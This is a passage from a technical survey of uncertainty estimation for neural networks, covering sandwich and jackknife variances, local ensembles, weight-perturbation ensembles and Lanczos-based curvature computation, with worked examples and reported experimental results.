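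If every squared residual equals σ², then σ² factors out of the sum and the sandwich variance becomes σ²gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. If G also equals H, this is the Laplace variance σ²gᵀH⁻¹g. The two formulas differ when the residuals are larger in some regions than in others, either because the outcomes are noisier there or because the model has the wrong shape. The sandwich formula does not distinguish between these causes.

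In the two-parameter example, examples 1 and 4 have residuals of size 1 and the other two have none.

| Test input | Inverse curvature | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 12.625 | 15.125 |
| (1, −1) | 12.625 | 10.125 |

At (1, 1), the squared bracket is 7.56 for each of the two badly fitted examples and 5.06 for each of the two that the model fits exactly. At (1, −1) these values are swapped, so the variance is lower. At (1, 0), all four examples count equally and the two formulas agree. With so few examples, the difference between (1, 1) and (1, −1) could easily be due to chance, because the formula estimates the noise at each training input from a single residual.

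If a network memorizes its training data, RUE's variance estimate is zero, as with the inverse curvature. Every residual is then zero, so RUE simulates the same network every time. Real bootstrap copies would still differ, because each would memorize a different sample.

*Ribbon* (Gibson, Tipton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with Dirichlet weights, which are positive random weights that sum to one. Setting the Dirichlet parameter α to 1 gives the Bayesian bootstrap. Changing α from 1 multiplies the variance at every input by the same factor, roughly 1/α for a large dataset. Tuning α on held-out data can therefore correct the overall scale of the variance, but not its relative size at different inputs.

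They tested the method on noisy samples of a sine curve. The noise grew with distance from zero, but the Laplace approximation assumed it was constant. Each method used a network with ten hidden units to produce 90% bands for the true curve. Over ten trials, the bands from their method contained the true curve at 90% of the test points inside the training range, compared with 75% for the Laplace approximation and 74% for networks actually retrained on bootstrap samples. A method that only imitated retraining well should have had coverage close to 74%. The tuned α probably accounts for much of the difference, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the simulated retraining is.

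The two formulas may differ less on real data. On the small digit and photograph classifiers in the previous section, the inverse Hessian and the sandwich ranked the images in almost the same order.

### Detecting large errors

Schulam and Saria tested whether RUE can identify the predictions that are far off. They used eight regression datasets, on subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, with twenty random train-test splits of each. For the larger datasets, they kept only about 600 training examples to imitate a shortage of data. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and was the same throughout. For each split they trained it once and gave every test prediction an uncertainty score from each of four methods:

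- RUE.
- The Laplace approximation, with networks sampled from the Gaussian posterior.
- A density estimate of the training inputs, which rates a prediction as uncertain if few training inputs lie nearby.
- A variant of RUE that moves the parameters by one gradient step on the bootstrap sample, without using the Hessian.

The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded a threshold, which they varied from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors. They then computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

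RUE did better than the other three methods on most datasets and at most thresholds. Its scores separated wrong from correct predictions well at every threshold on the energy-efficiency data, but no method reached 0.56 on the power-plant data. The researchers also turned the scores into predictive distributions, whose likelihood was competitive with that of deep ensembles on some datasets but not better.

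Some of RUE's advantage over Laplace may come from the way the Laplace baseline made predictions rather than from the sandwich formula. That baseline ran the full network on sampled weights, which often works badly for the reasons given in the previous section. The one-gradient-step baseline is more informative. It uses the same bootstrap weights and loss gradients as RUE, so the difference between them shows what the curvature adds. RUE was generally better at detecting errors, but its advantage in likelihood was small.

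For both RUE and Laplace, Schulam and Saria chose the damping λ so that the smallest eigenvalue of the damped Hessian was at least one. In the two-parameter example, this rule adds 0.96 and changes the Hessian to diag(4.96, 1). The sandwich variances fall to 0.08 at (1, 0), 0.18 at (1, 1) and 0.02 at (1, −1). The input (1, −1) now has the lowest variance, although the data barely constrain θ₂, because the damped changes in θ₁ and θ₂ are similar in size and largely cancel there. In this example, damping changes how the inputs rank by variance as well as the size of the variances. If λ is much larger than all the eigenvalues, H⁻¹ is nearly a multiple of the identity and RUE approaches the one-gradient-step baseline.

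The threshold of one also depends on how the software defines the loss. Schulam and Saria summed the loss over the examples. Dawid and colleagues applied RUE to a network with 1,675 parameters that identifies phases of a quantum system. They used the mean loss, which makes the eigenvalues smaller by a factor of n. They still raised every eigenvalue by slightly more than one beyond the amount needed to remove the negative ones, which is much heavier damping relative to the curvature than the same shift would be with a summed loss.

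Even so, their results made physical sense. The variance was highest near the boundary between the two phases, on the inputs that the network misclassified. The region of high variance was also narrower for a system with 14 sites than for one with 12, which matches the sharper physical transition in the larger system. Their score was the variance of the loss, and they computed it as if the predicted label were correct, so the estimate did not use the true labels of the test inputs.

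Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained one small convolutional network on MNIST digits and used influence functions to simulate 100 bootstrap networks. They then computed the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which measures how much knowing the parameters would reduce the uncertainty about the label. The results correlated with those from dropout but were about a tenth as large. Jain and Bates suspect that this is because all the simulated networks come from one training run, so their spread contains no seed variance. Another possible reason is that the simulation changed only the last two layers. Dropout doesn't retrain the network either, so the experiment doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

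### Leaving out one example at a time

The jackknife, an older resampling method than the bootstrap, refits the model n times, leaving out a different example each time, and adds up the squared changes in the prediction. To first order, removing example i changes the prediction at x by g(x)ᵀH⁻¹ times the loss gradient of that example. The squares of these changes add up to gᵀH⁻¹LLᵀH⁻¹g again, so the simulated bootstrap and the first-order jackknife give the same variance.

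For a linear model, the exact change has a simple formula. If f₋ᵢ is the model fitted without example i, eᵢ is the label minus the prediction, and hᵢᵢ = g(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹g(xᵢ), then

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(xᵢ) · eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

The leverage hᵢᵢ measures how much the fitted value for example i changes with that example's own label. Dividing the training residual by 1 − hᵢᵢ gives the error the model would make on example i if it were trained without it. In the two-parameter example every leverage is 0.5, so the exact changes are twice the first-order ones and the variances are four times as large: 0.5 at (1, 0), 60.5 at (1, 1) and 40.5 at (1, −1). The usual correction for the number of parameters only doubles the first-order variances, so the jackknife is more conservative here.

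The correction matters most for a network that nearly memorizes its training data. Its residuals are close to zero, but its leverages are close to one, so dividing each residual by one minus its leverage can still give a realistic estimate of the error on unseen examples.

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, use simulated leave-one-out networks to build prediction intervals. For each training example i, they estimate the parameters without that example, then compute the absolute error rᵢ on the omitted example and the prediction f₋ᵢ(x) at the test input. The lower end of the interval is the α quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) − rᵢ, and the upper end is the 1 − α quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) + rᵢ. The errors rᵢ are the same for every test input, so they set a basic width that allows for noise in the outcome. Only the spread of the predictions f₋ᵢ(x) makes some intervals wider than others.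 RUE's variance contains only this spread, so an interval based on it alone would be too narrow to cover new outcomes.

The intervals contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α, whatever the model, so a 90% target guarantees 80% coverage. This guarantee requires exact leave-one-out parameters, which would take an infinite series of influence functions of increasing order. Alaa and van der Schaar used the first two orders. On four regression datasets, the intervals covered between 94% and 99.8% of the test outcomes, so they were wider than necessary.

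On a noisy cubic curve with few training examples at the edges, the second-order terms correctly made the intervals wider at the edges. With only the first-order terms, the intervals had the same width everywhere. Leaving out one example changes a prediction very little, so the errors rᵢ probably dominated the width. RUE doesn't have this problem because it uses only the variation in the predictions. Alaa and van der Schaar consider the main limitation of their method to be that its computation grows in proportion to both the number of examples and the number of parameters.

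### Separating noisy data from missing data

A high variance may mean that the training data near an input are noisy, or that there are few of them. The remedies differ: clean the labels in one case, collect more examples in the other. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, use two estimators to distinguish these cases. With G for the Gauss-Newton matrix and M = (G + λI)⁻¹, their formulas are

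Ho = σ̂² g(x)ᵀ M G M g(x),

HeC3 = g(x)ᵀ M [Σᵢ uᵢ² g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ] M g(x), with uᵢ = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

Ho, short for "homoscedastic", assumes that the noise variance is the same everywhere and estimates it by σ̂², the average squared training residual. It describes how much the prediction would vary if the training inputs stayed fixed and only the label noise changed. Without damping, Ho is the Laplace variance. HeC3, named after a "heteroscedasticity-consistent" estimator from econometrics, is the jackknife variance of the linearized network, so it allows both the inputs and the noise to vary.

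The estimators were first tested on a small regression problem, where new datasets could be generated and the network retrained 100 times. With constant noise, both Ho and HeC3 matched the spread of the retrained networks. When the noise was concentrated in one region, Ho was too low there and too high elsewhere, while HeC3 stayed close to the true spread. When one region had few training examples, HeC3 again matched the spread, but Ho fell well short of it. These results are direct evidence that the formulas can reproduce resampling variance, though only for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and a single input.

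The ratio of the two estimators shows the local noise level. Both are sums over the training examples with the same similarity weights, so the weights that the two have in common cancel as follows:

σ̂² · HeC3 / Ho = Σᵢ ωᵢ uᵢ²,

where the ωᵢ are the squared similarities between x and each training example, rescaled to add up to one. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared leave-one-out errors near x. In the two-parameter example, with the plain residuals in place of uᵢ, this average is 0.60 at (1, 1), 0.50 at (1, 0) and 0.40 at (1, −1). A shortage of data raises HeC3 and Ho together, so it largely cancels out of the ratio.

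To test this, Nodet and George used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They merged the ten original classes at random into two. In the training data, they gave random labels to all the images from one original class and removed another original class. In one run, for example, the trousers had random labels and the bags were removed. They trained networks to tell the two merged classes apart, then used each score to pick out the test images from the noisy class or from the missing class among all the test images. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over five runs.

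| Dataset | Group | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noisy | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Missing | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noisy | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Missing | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The ratio identifies the noisy class almost perfectly, and much better than either variance alone. It is weak at identifying the missing class, as it should be if it measures noise. But the variances are not very good at finding the missing class either. Their best scores are 0.80 on MNIST and 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, where the results differed a lot between runs.

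Nodet and George then continued the training with either the noisy labels corrected or the missing images added, and checked which test predictions went from wrong to correct. For corrected labels, the ratio predicted these improvements with an AUROC of 0.91 on MNIST and 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST. For added images, no score had an AUROC above 0.81. The test somewhat favors the method because it gives a whole class completely random labels, whereas labeling errors in real data are usually rarer and more scattered.

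The weak results for missing data may be related to how these estimators treat flat directions. With damping, a direction of curvature hⱼ adds (vⱼᵀg)²/(hⱼ + λ) to the Laplace variance, apart from the factor σ², but only (vⱼᵀg)² hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)² to Ho. When hⱼ is zero, the Laplace term is at its largest and the Ho term is zero. Such a direction also adds nothing to HeC3 or RUE, because no training example has a gradient along it, so reweighting the examples cannot move the parameters that way. An image from a class missing from the training data can have much of its gradient in these directions.

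## Moving along the directions the training data leave free

Local ensembles measure how much a prediction changes when the parameters move along the flat directions of the loss that RUE misses. Madras and colleagues take the prediction gradient at a test input, remove its components along the most curved directions, and use the length of the remainder as an uncertainty score. If the remainder is long, a small parameter change can alter the prediction while hardly affecting the training loss.

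### The score and its proof

Sort the Hessian's eigenvectors v₁, …, v_p by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, largest first, and choose a number m. The first m eigenvectors count as steep and the rest as flat. The matrix P = Σ_{j>m} vⱼvⱼᵀ projects any vector onto the space that the flat eigenvectors span. The score is

E_m(x) = ‖P g(x)‖ = ‖g(x) − Σ_{j≤m} (vⱼᵀg(x)) vⱼ‖.

The right-hand side needs only the m steep eigenvectors, which the Lanczos algorithm can find without storing the Hessian. Sorting the eigenvalues by absolute value counts strongly negative ones as steep. A step along the eigenvector of a strongly negative eigenvalue would noticeably lower the training loss, so the new model and the original would not fit the data equally well.

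For the proof, let z be a random parameter change with mean zero and covariance εI, which means that it has variance ε in every direction. Let δ = Pz be the part of z in the flat directions. To first order, δ changes the prediction at x by gᵀδ = gᵀPz. Since P is symmetric and PP = P, the variance of this change is

gᵀP(εI)Pᵀg = ε gᵀPg = ε‖Pg‖² = ε E_m(x)².

The standard deviation of the prediction is therefore √ε · E_m(x), and the factor √ε is the same at every input. The proof doesn't need a prior, a Gaussian distribution or an invertible Hessian.

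The method assumes that the change δ leaves the training loss almost the same. On average, δ raises the loss by ½ε Σ_{j>m} hⱼ. Each eigenvalue hⱼ in this sum is small, but a large network has many of them. With a million flat directions of curvature 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.5. Larger networks therefore need a smaller ε for the models to fit the training data equally well.

In the two-parameter example, the Hessian is diag(4, 0.04). With m = 1, local ensembles remove the first coordinate of the gradient, so the score is |x₂|. The score is 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1) and (1, −1). It is also 0 at (100, 0), although the first coordinate never exceeds 1 in the training data. The Laplace variance at (100, 0) is 0.125 × 100² = 1,250, because even a small error in θ₁ has a large effect there. Local ensembles ignore that error because the data determine θ₁ much better than θ₂.

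Madras and colleagues originally called E_m an extrapolation score. They renamed it an underspecification score in a later version of the paper, retitled *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, without changing the proof or the results tables. The new name is more accurate because the input (100, 0) requires extrapolation but scores 0, while an input close to the training data can have a high score if the data don't determine its prediction.

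### Why the score drops the inverse eigenvalues

The squared score is Σ_{j>m} (vⱼᵀg)². Unlike the Laplace variance, it leaves out the steep directions and does not divide by the curvature.

If the second feature is 0 in all four training inputs, the best fit for θ₁ is still 1, but any value of θ₂ fits equally well, and the Hessian is diag(4, 0). This matrix has no inverse, so the Laplace variance and the simulated bootstrap both require damping. With damping, the Laplace variance of θ₂ is the prior variance. The eigenvectors haven't changed, so the scores are still 0, 1 and 1. Madras and colleagues argue that a nearly singular Hessian is a sign of underspecification, and their method uses the near-singularity as its signal instead of correcting it.

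Dividing by very small eigenvalues is questionable even when the inverse exists. Steps of length 1 along directions with eigenvalues of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ both change the loss by less than a millionth. The two directions are therefore nearly indistinguishable from the data, but the inverse gives the second a hundred times the weight of the first.

Damping is a gradual version of the cutoff at m in local ensembles. Multiplying the damped inverse by λ doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, and it gives direction j the weight λ/(hⱼ + λ), which is close to 1 if hⱼ is much smaller than λ and close to 0 if hⱼ is much larger. In the original example with λ = 0.4, the weights are 0.09 for θ₁ and 0.91 for θ₂, where local ensembles use 0 and 1.

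Tests suggest that the choice between local ensembles and the linearized Laplace approximation matters little. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) trained a network with 4 million parameters on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and held out faces with certain attributes. They then used each method's uncertainty scores to detect the held-out faces and images of food. With the same memory limit, the two methods' AUROCs differed by at most about 0.01 in all four tests.

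The quality of the curvature estimate may matter more. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) compares local ensembles with its own method, which uses gradual weights and replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. Local ensembles added little computation but were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs on many of the six tasks, especially with large models and datasets. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because the eigenvectors for local ensembles were computed from small batches of data.

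Leaving out the steep directions removes the noise variance σ² from the score, so the score cannot detect uncertainty caused by noisy labels near a prediction. RUE can detect this uncertainty as long as the Hessian is well conditioned.

### Choosing m and the scale

If m is too low, the flat set includes directions that the data determine well, and the score overstates the uncertainty. If m is too high, the score leaves out directions that the data do not determine. In the two-parameter example, the score at m = 0 is the full length of the gradient, which is 1 at (1, 0) and 1.41 at the other two inputs, and at m = 2 it is 0 everywhere.

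Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest m for which the loss is nearly flat in all the remaining directions, but leave a test for this flatness to future work. If the data determine every parameter well, no suitable m exists. In practice, memory often limits m, because the method has to store m vectors, each as long as the parameter list. Trying smaller values takes little extra computation, since the eigenvectors for a large m include those for every smaller one.

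The scale ε is also unknown. It doesn't affect the ranking of inputs, but without it the score is not a variance in the units of the prediction. One way to set ε is to decide how much extra training loss to accept. In the two-parameter example, a change in θ₂ with variance ε raises the loss by 0.02ε on average, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives ε = 0.5 and a predictive standard deviation of 0.71 at (1, 1). If the second feature is always 0 in the training data, any ε satisfies the tolerance.

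Maximizing the evidence can set ε, just as it can set the prior variance for the Laplace approximation. Miani and colleagues derive a closed form for the case where the parameters vary only along exactly flat directions. The maximum is at ε = ‖θ*‖²/k, where k is the number of directions that the data determine. (Their paper prints this ratio as 1/ε, but maximizing the evidence gives ε.) When the second feature is always 0, k and ε are both 1, and the size of θ₁ again determines the assumed spread of θ₂.

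### The loss gradient as an alternative

The proof also works if the gradient of the loss at the test input replaces the prediction gradient. The score is then proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. Computing the loss requires a label, which is unavailable at test time, so Madras and colleagues compute a score for each possible label and take the smallest.

For a network with two classes and one logit, let p be the predicted probability of class 1, y the label and g the gradient of the logit. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (p − y)g, so the smaller of the two scores is

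min(p, 1 − p) · ‖Pg‖.

The first factor, one minus the highest class probability, is itself a common confidence score and requires no curvature. The loss variant can therefore detect errors from the classifier's uncertainty, even if the flat directions provide no information.

### Networks with known blind spots

Madras and colleagues tested the score on networks whose training data had a deliberate gap. In the simplest case, they trained small networks to fit a noisy sine curve on inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, then tested them on inputs from −3 to 4. The score roughly followed the spread of twenty retrained networks, which disagreed most outside the training range and less in the gap between 0 and 1. For one of the networks, the score separated inputs inside the training data from those outside it with an AUROC above 0.9 at m = 2. Separation was best at m = 10, and at larger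 values the method began to remove directions that mattered.

The network had only about 20 parameters, so m = 10 removes around half of the directions. The experiment also seems to have used the loss variant, with ten candidate outcomes between −1 and 1. With squared error, this variant's score is proportional to the distance between the prediction and the nearest candidate. A prediction far outside this range would get a high score regardless of the curvature, which may explain some of the result.

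The second experiment added features to four tabular datasets, on house prices, diabetes, abalone and wine quality. Each added feature was a weighted average of two existing ones, x̃ = βxᵢ + (1 − β)xⱼ. In half of the test data, x̃ was drawn independently, so each value looked normal but the relation no longer held. In the training data, the relation creates exactly flat directions, because a hidden unit's input stays the same if its weights on x̃, xᵢ and xⱼ change by c, −cβ and −c(1 − β). The first hidden layer had 20 units, so each added feature creates 20 such directions. When the relation fails, the weight changes no longer cancel and the prediction moves.

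The score detected the broken relations better than three baselines that measured distance to the nearest familiar example, in either the inputs or the network's internal activations. This held for every number of added features, and adding noise to the relation made little difference. The test shows that the method can find flat directions when the setup guarantees they exist, but it doesn't show how often real blind spots take this form.

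The CelebA experiment is a harder test. Madras and colleagues trained networks with 1.37 million parameters to predict a label, either "male" or "attractive", using only images in which the label matched an attribute, either eyeglasses or a hat. For example, in one training set every man wore eyeglasses and no woman did. The error rate was between 1% and 6% on new images that followed this pattern and between 90% and 98% on images that broke it, so the networks had mostly learned to detect the attribute. The table shows the AUROC for the task of giving higher scores to the images that broke the pattern.

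| Method | Male, eyeglasses | Male, hat | Attractive, eyeglasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus highest probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Distance to nearest image (pixels) | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

The loss variant was well above chance for "male" but below chance for "attractive". It was within about 0.03 of the score based only on the highest probability in every column, so the flat directions added little. The prediction variant, which the proof describes most directly, was best in one column and much worse than chance in another. Madras and colleagues report that their method was best in most settings, but they count the better of the two variants in each column. A user without labeled examples from the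 blind spot would not know which variant to choose.

They suggest that some of the networks had not converged well enough. In the two columns where a local ensemble was significantly better than the baselines, the most negative eigenvalue was smaller in magnitude relative to the largest positive one, and the results improved as m increased toward 3,000. Another possible explanation is that a network that recognizes the label instead of the attribute is too far in parameter space for small steps to reach.

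In the last experiment, the researchers used the score to choose which images to label. They started with twenty labeled images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, two per class. In each round they retrained the network and added the ten images with the highest loss-variant scores from a random pool of 500. The error rate fell faster than when they added ten images at random, and the advantage grew in later rounds. They used only m = 10 eigenvectors and found no improvement with more. Removing so few directions may leave the score close to the length of the full loss gradient, which is large for images that the network is unsure about. Because the experiment compared the score only with random choice, it cannot show whether the curvature helped.

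### Drawing whole models around one solution

The local ensemble method computes a single score per input without producing the models that the score describes. Other methods create such models by changing the trained parameters and running the network with each new set. The models' predictions can then be averaged, as in a deep ensemble.

The simplest version does not use curvature. *PEP* (Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation; Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues, 2020) makes five or ten copies of the trained network, adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights of each, and averages their predicted probabilities. It chooses σ to maximize the likelihood of held-out data, which rises to a clear peak as σ grows and then drops sharply. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best σ was between 0.001 and 0.003.

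Adding equal noise in all directions preserves the fit only if the noise is small, because some of it falls along steep directions. In the two-parameter example, the noise raises the loss by ½σ²(4 + 0.04) on average, and 99% of this comes from θ₁. If we allow an average increase of 0.01, σ² can be about 0.005, which gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0.07 at (1, 0) and 0.10 at (1, 1). Moving only along the flat direction, with the same tolerance, gives standard deviations of 0 and 0.71. Equal noise therefore hides most of the difference between a prediction that the data determine and one that they don't.

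The gain in likelihood has a simple approximation. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on held-out example i, and let H be the Hessian of the summed held-out loss. For small σ,

gain ≈ ½σ² [Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² − tr H].

For a correctly specified model at its optimum, the two terms in the bracket cancel on average. If the network has overfitted, the held-out gradients can exceed the curvature, and then the noise helps. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mehrtash and colleagues confirmed that the gain grew with overfitting, measured as the gap between test and training loss.

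The method improved all six ImageNet classifiers tested. The largest gain was for DenseNet169, whose average test loss fell from 1.035 to 0.940 and whose error rate fell from 25.3% to 23.7%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, reduced the loss only to 1.007 and cannot change the error rate. On five smaller benchmarks, temperature scaling reduced the loss more than the noise did, which suggests that there the noise mainly softened overconfident probabilities. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked far better than adding noise. On CIFAR-10, it cut the error rate from 33.0% to 22.9%, while the noise left it almost unchanged.

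An accuracy gain from perturbed copies of a network is weak evidence that their disagreement measures uncertainty about the parameters. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add random noise to the weights of a pretrained language model many times, keep the copies that do best on a task, and combine their answers. They attribute the gains to a dense neighborhood of specialized models around the pretrained weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that much of the gain is possible without changing the weights. Its method adds the same vector to the model's output logits for every input. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble with noisy weights.

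### Keeping the training predictions fixed

Miani, Roy and Hauberg perturb the trained parameters θ* without changing the linearized network's predictions on the training data. They draw noise z and use the parameters θ* + Pz, where P projects onto the directions in which the Gauss-Newton matrix is exactly zero. They prefer this matrix to the Hessian because moving in a direction in which the Hessian is zero can still change individual predictions. The total loss stays flat in such a direction, but only because the effects of those changes on the loss may offset one another.

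The linearized network then has zero variance at every training input. At a test input, the variance is positive unless the prediction gradient there is a linear combination of the gradients at the training inputs. In the two-parameter example, both eigenvalues are positive, so P is zero and every draw is the trained model. If the second feature is always 0 in the training data, the draws are (1, z₂), and their predictions agree on all the training data but differ at the input (1, 1). The method suits data with little noise and networks with more parameters than training constraints. Miani and colleagues say that its use with noisy data is unresolved.

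On Fashion-MNIST, the sampled models were as accurate as the trained network, at 89.7%, while a Laplace approximation that kept only the diagonal of the matrix fell to 85.5%. The variance of the logits detected images from other datasets better than the highest predicted probability did. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for MNIST digits and from 0.66 to 0.87 for Japanese characters. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of house numbers, it rose only from 0.874 to 0.881.

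Another version of the method, for networks with many outputs, needs less computation because it preserves only the loss on each training example. With ten classes, this imposes one constraint per image instead of ten, so the class probabilities can still change a lot. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.5% and the average test loss rose from 0.42 to 2.64. The method preserves the training losses only to first order, and the steps were evidently too large for that approximation to hold.

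### Repairing the network after a perturbation

Long steps along a flat direction can still damage the fit, as they do in the product network θ₁θ₂x with the trained solution (1, 1). A second change to the parameters can correct this. If θ₁ rises to 1.5, setting θ₂ to 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 returns the product θ₁θ₂ to 1 and restores the original prediction.

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, applies the same idea to whole layers. The method builds each model in three steps:

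1. Add a random change to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Run a set of training inputs through the changed layer. Labels are not needed.
3. Refit the next layer's weights by least squares, so that its outputs on these inputs match those of the original network as closely as possible. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

The correction can fail at a new input x. Let Δh(x) be the change in the hidden layer's output at x, and let Θ be the original weights of the next layer. The output of that layer then changes by

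r(x) = Θ [Δh(x) − Σᵢ αᵢ(x) Δh(xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the training inputs used for the refit. The coefficients αᵢ(x) come from the least-squares fit and approximately express the hidden output at x as a combination of the hidden outputs at the training inputs. The models agree at x if the same combination also predicts how the hidden output changes. Local ensembles similarly remove the part of a gradient that the training data account for, but this formula is exact for large changes. In Quint's experiments, a linear approximation was accurate only for changes 30 to 300 times smaller than the ones the method used.

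The method mainly saves training time. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that took 8,010 seconds to train, creating the ensemble took at most about 100 seconds more, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Each prediction still requires one evaluation per model. The method detected images from other datasets slightly better than five separately trained networks did, with an AUROC of 91.6% against 91.1% for similar datasets and 95.1% against 94.6% for very different ones. The five networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 96.6% against 95.6%.

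On ImageNet, Quint applied the method to a pretrained vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters, and accuracy fell only from 81.07% to 80.83%. Compared with the same random changes without the correction, the corrected changes raised AUROC from 72.5% to 76.5% for images similar to the training images and from 84.4% to 87.9% for very different ones. A simple measure of distance from the training images in the network's last layer did better than both, at 78.8% and 92.6%.

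Quint also tested networks that predict the motion of simulated robots, using transitions from random actions as the unfamiliar data. On nine of the 11 robots and tasks, the method detected these transitions better than five other methods, including deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation. In a separate set of runs, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for three of the robots but only 0.34 for a humanoid, where the models usually disagreed less on the unfamiliar transitions than on the familiar ones. Models can agree on unfamiliar inputs because the correction can work even far from the training data.

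## Computing the estimate for large networks

For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries, which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would take on the order of 10²¹ operations. Nodet and George report that recent architectures have up to 10¹⁰ parameters, a thousand times as many. Methods for large networks therefore never build the full matrix. Some multiply the Hessian by vectors to find the directions in which the loss curves most, and others replace it with a simpler matrix that is easy to store and invert.

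### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The product Hv of the Hessian and a vector v describes how the loss gradient changes when the parameters move along v. Software that computes gradients can also compute this product, with a method that Pearlmutter published in 1994:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Take its dot product with v, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the parameters.

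In the two-parameter example, the gradient after a change δ is (4δ₁, 0.04δ₂). Its dot product with v = (1, 1) is 4δ₁ + 0.04δ₂, and the derivatives of this sum with respect to δ are (4, 0.04), which is Hv. This method stores a few vectors of length p. Products with the Gauss-Newton matrix can be computed in a similar way, and Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, estimate that one product takes twice as much computation as a gradient.

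An exact product takes a full pass over the training data. Thousands of exact products can take more computation than training, so people often estimate each product from a few small batches.

### The Lanczos iteration

The Lanczos iteration uses these products to find the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1 and repeats four steps for k = 1, 2, …, m:

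1. Compute z = Hqₖ.
2. Record αₖ = qₖᵀz, the curvature along qₖ.
3. Subtract from z its components along qₖ and qₖ₋₁.
4. Record the length βₖ of the remainder, and divide the remainder by βₖ to get qₖ₊₁.

Repeated multiplication by H amplifies the directions with large eigenvalues, so the span of the vectors qₖ soon comes close to containing them. The recorded numbers form a small m × m matrix T, with the αs on the diagonal and the βs directly above and below it. The largest eigenvalues of T approximate those of H, and the eigenvectors of T give the weights for combining the qₖ into approximate eigenvectors of H.

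In the example, let q₁ = (1, 1)/√2. Then Hq₁ = (4, 0.04)/√2 and α₁ = 2.02. Subtracting α₁q₁ from Hq₁ leaves (1.98, −1.98)/√2, so β₁ = 1.98, q₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and α₂ is also 2.02. The matrix T has 2.02 on the diagonal and 1.98 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2.02 ± 1.98, or 4 and 0.04, the same as those of H.

Step 3 removes only two components because the others are already zero. The vector Hqⱼ is a combination of q₁, …, qⱼ₊₁, so it is perpendicular to qₖ whenever k > j + 1. Because H is symmetric, Hqₖ then has no component along qⱼ, so the iteration needs only the last three vectors in working memory.

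That argument assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding leaves a tiny component along the directions the iteration has already found, and each multiplication by H amplifies it. Paige showed in 1980 that the new vectors gain components along exactly those eigenvectors that have already converged, so the iteration finds them again. Miani and colleagues ran 40 steps on a network with 44,000 parameters and got several copies of the same eigenvectors. Subtracting the same direction's contribution twice from the squared gradient length would make the local ensemble score too low.

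The usual fix is to subtract from each new vector its components along all previous ones. Madras and colleagues do this twice per step, which keeps the vectors perpendicular to within about machine precision. However, all the vectors then have to stay in memory. For a network with 10 million parameters, at 4 bytes per number, 3,000 eigenvectors take 120 GB, while three vectors take 120 MB. Even for the 1.37-million-parameter networks in the celebrity-face experiment, 3,000 eigenvectors take about 16 GB.

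The method reuses the stored eigenvectors for every later prediction. For each test input, it computes one gradient and takes its dot product with each eigenvector, which requires 30 billion multiplications for the larger network.

Small batches cause a different error. For the celebrity-face networks, Madras and colleagues estimated each product from five batches of 16 images. Each step multiplies by a slightly different matrix, so the vectors stay perpendicular but approximate the true eigenvectors less well. If an estimated vector has a cosine similarity of c with the true eigenvector, a share 1 − c² (19% at c = 0.9) of the gradient's squared component along that eigenvector stays in the score, unless another estimated vector removes it. This inflates the scores of familiar inputs most, because their gradients lie mainly along the steep directions.

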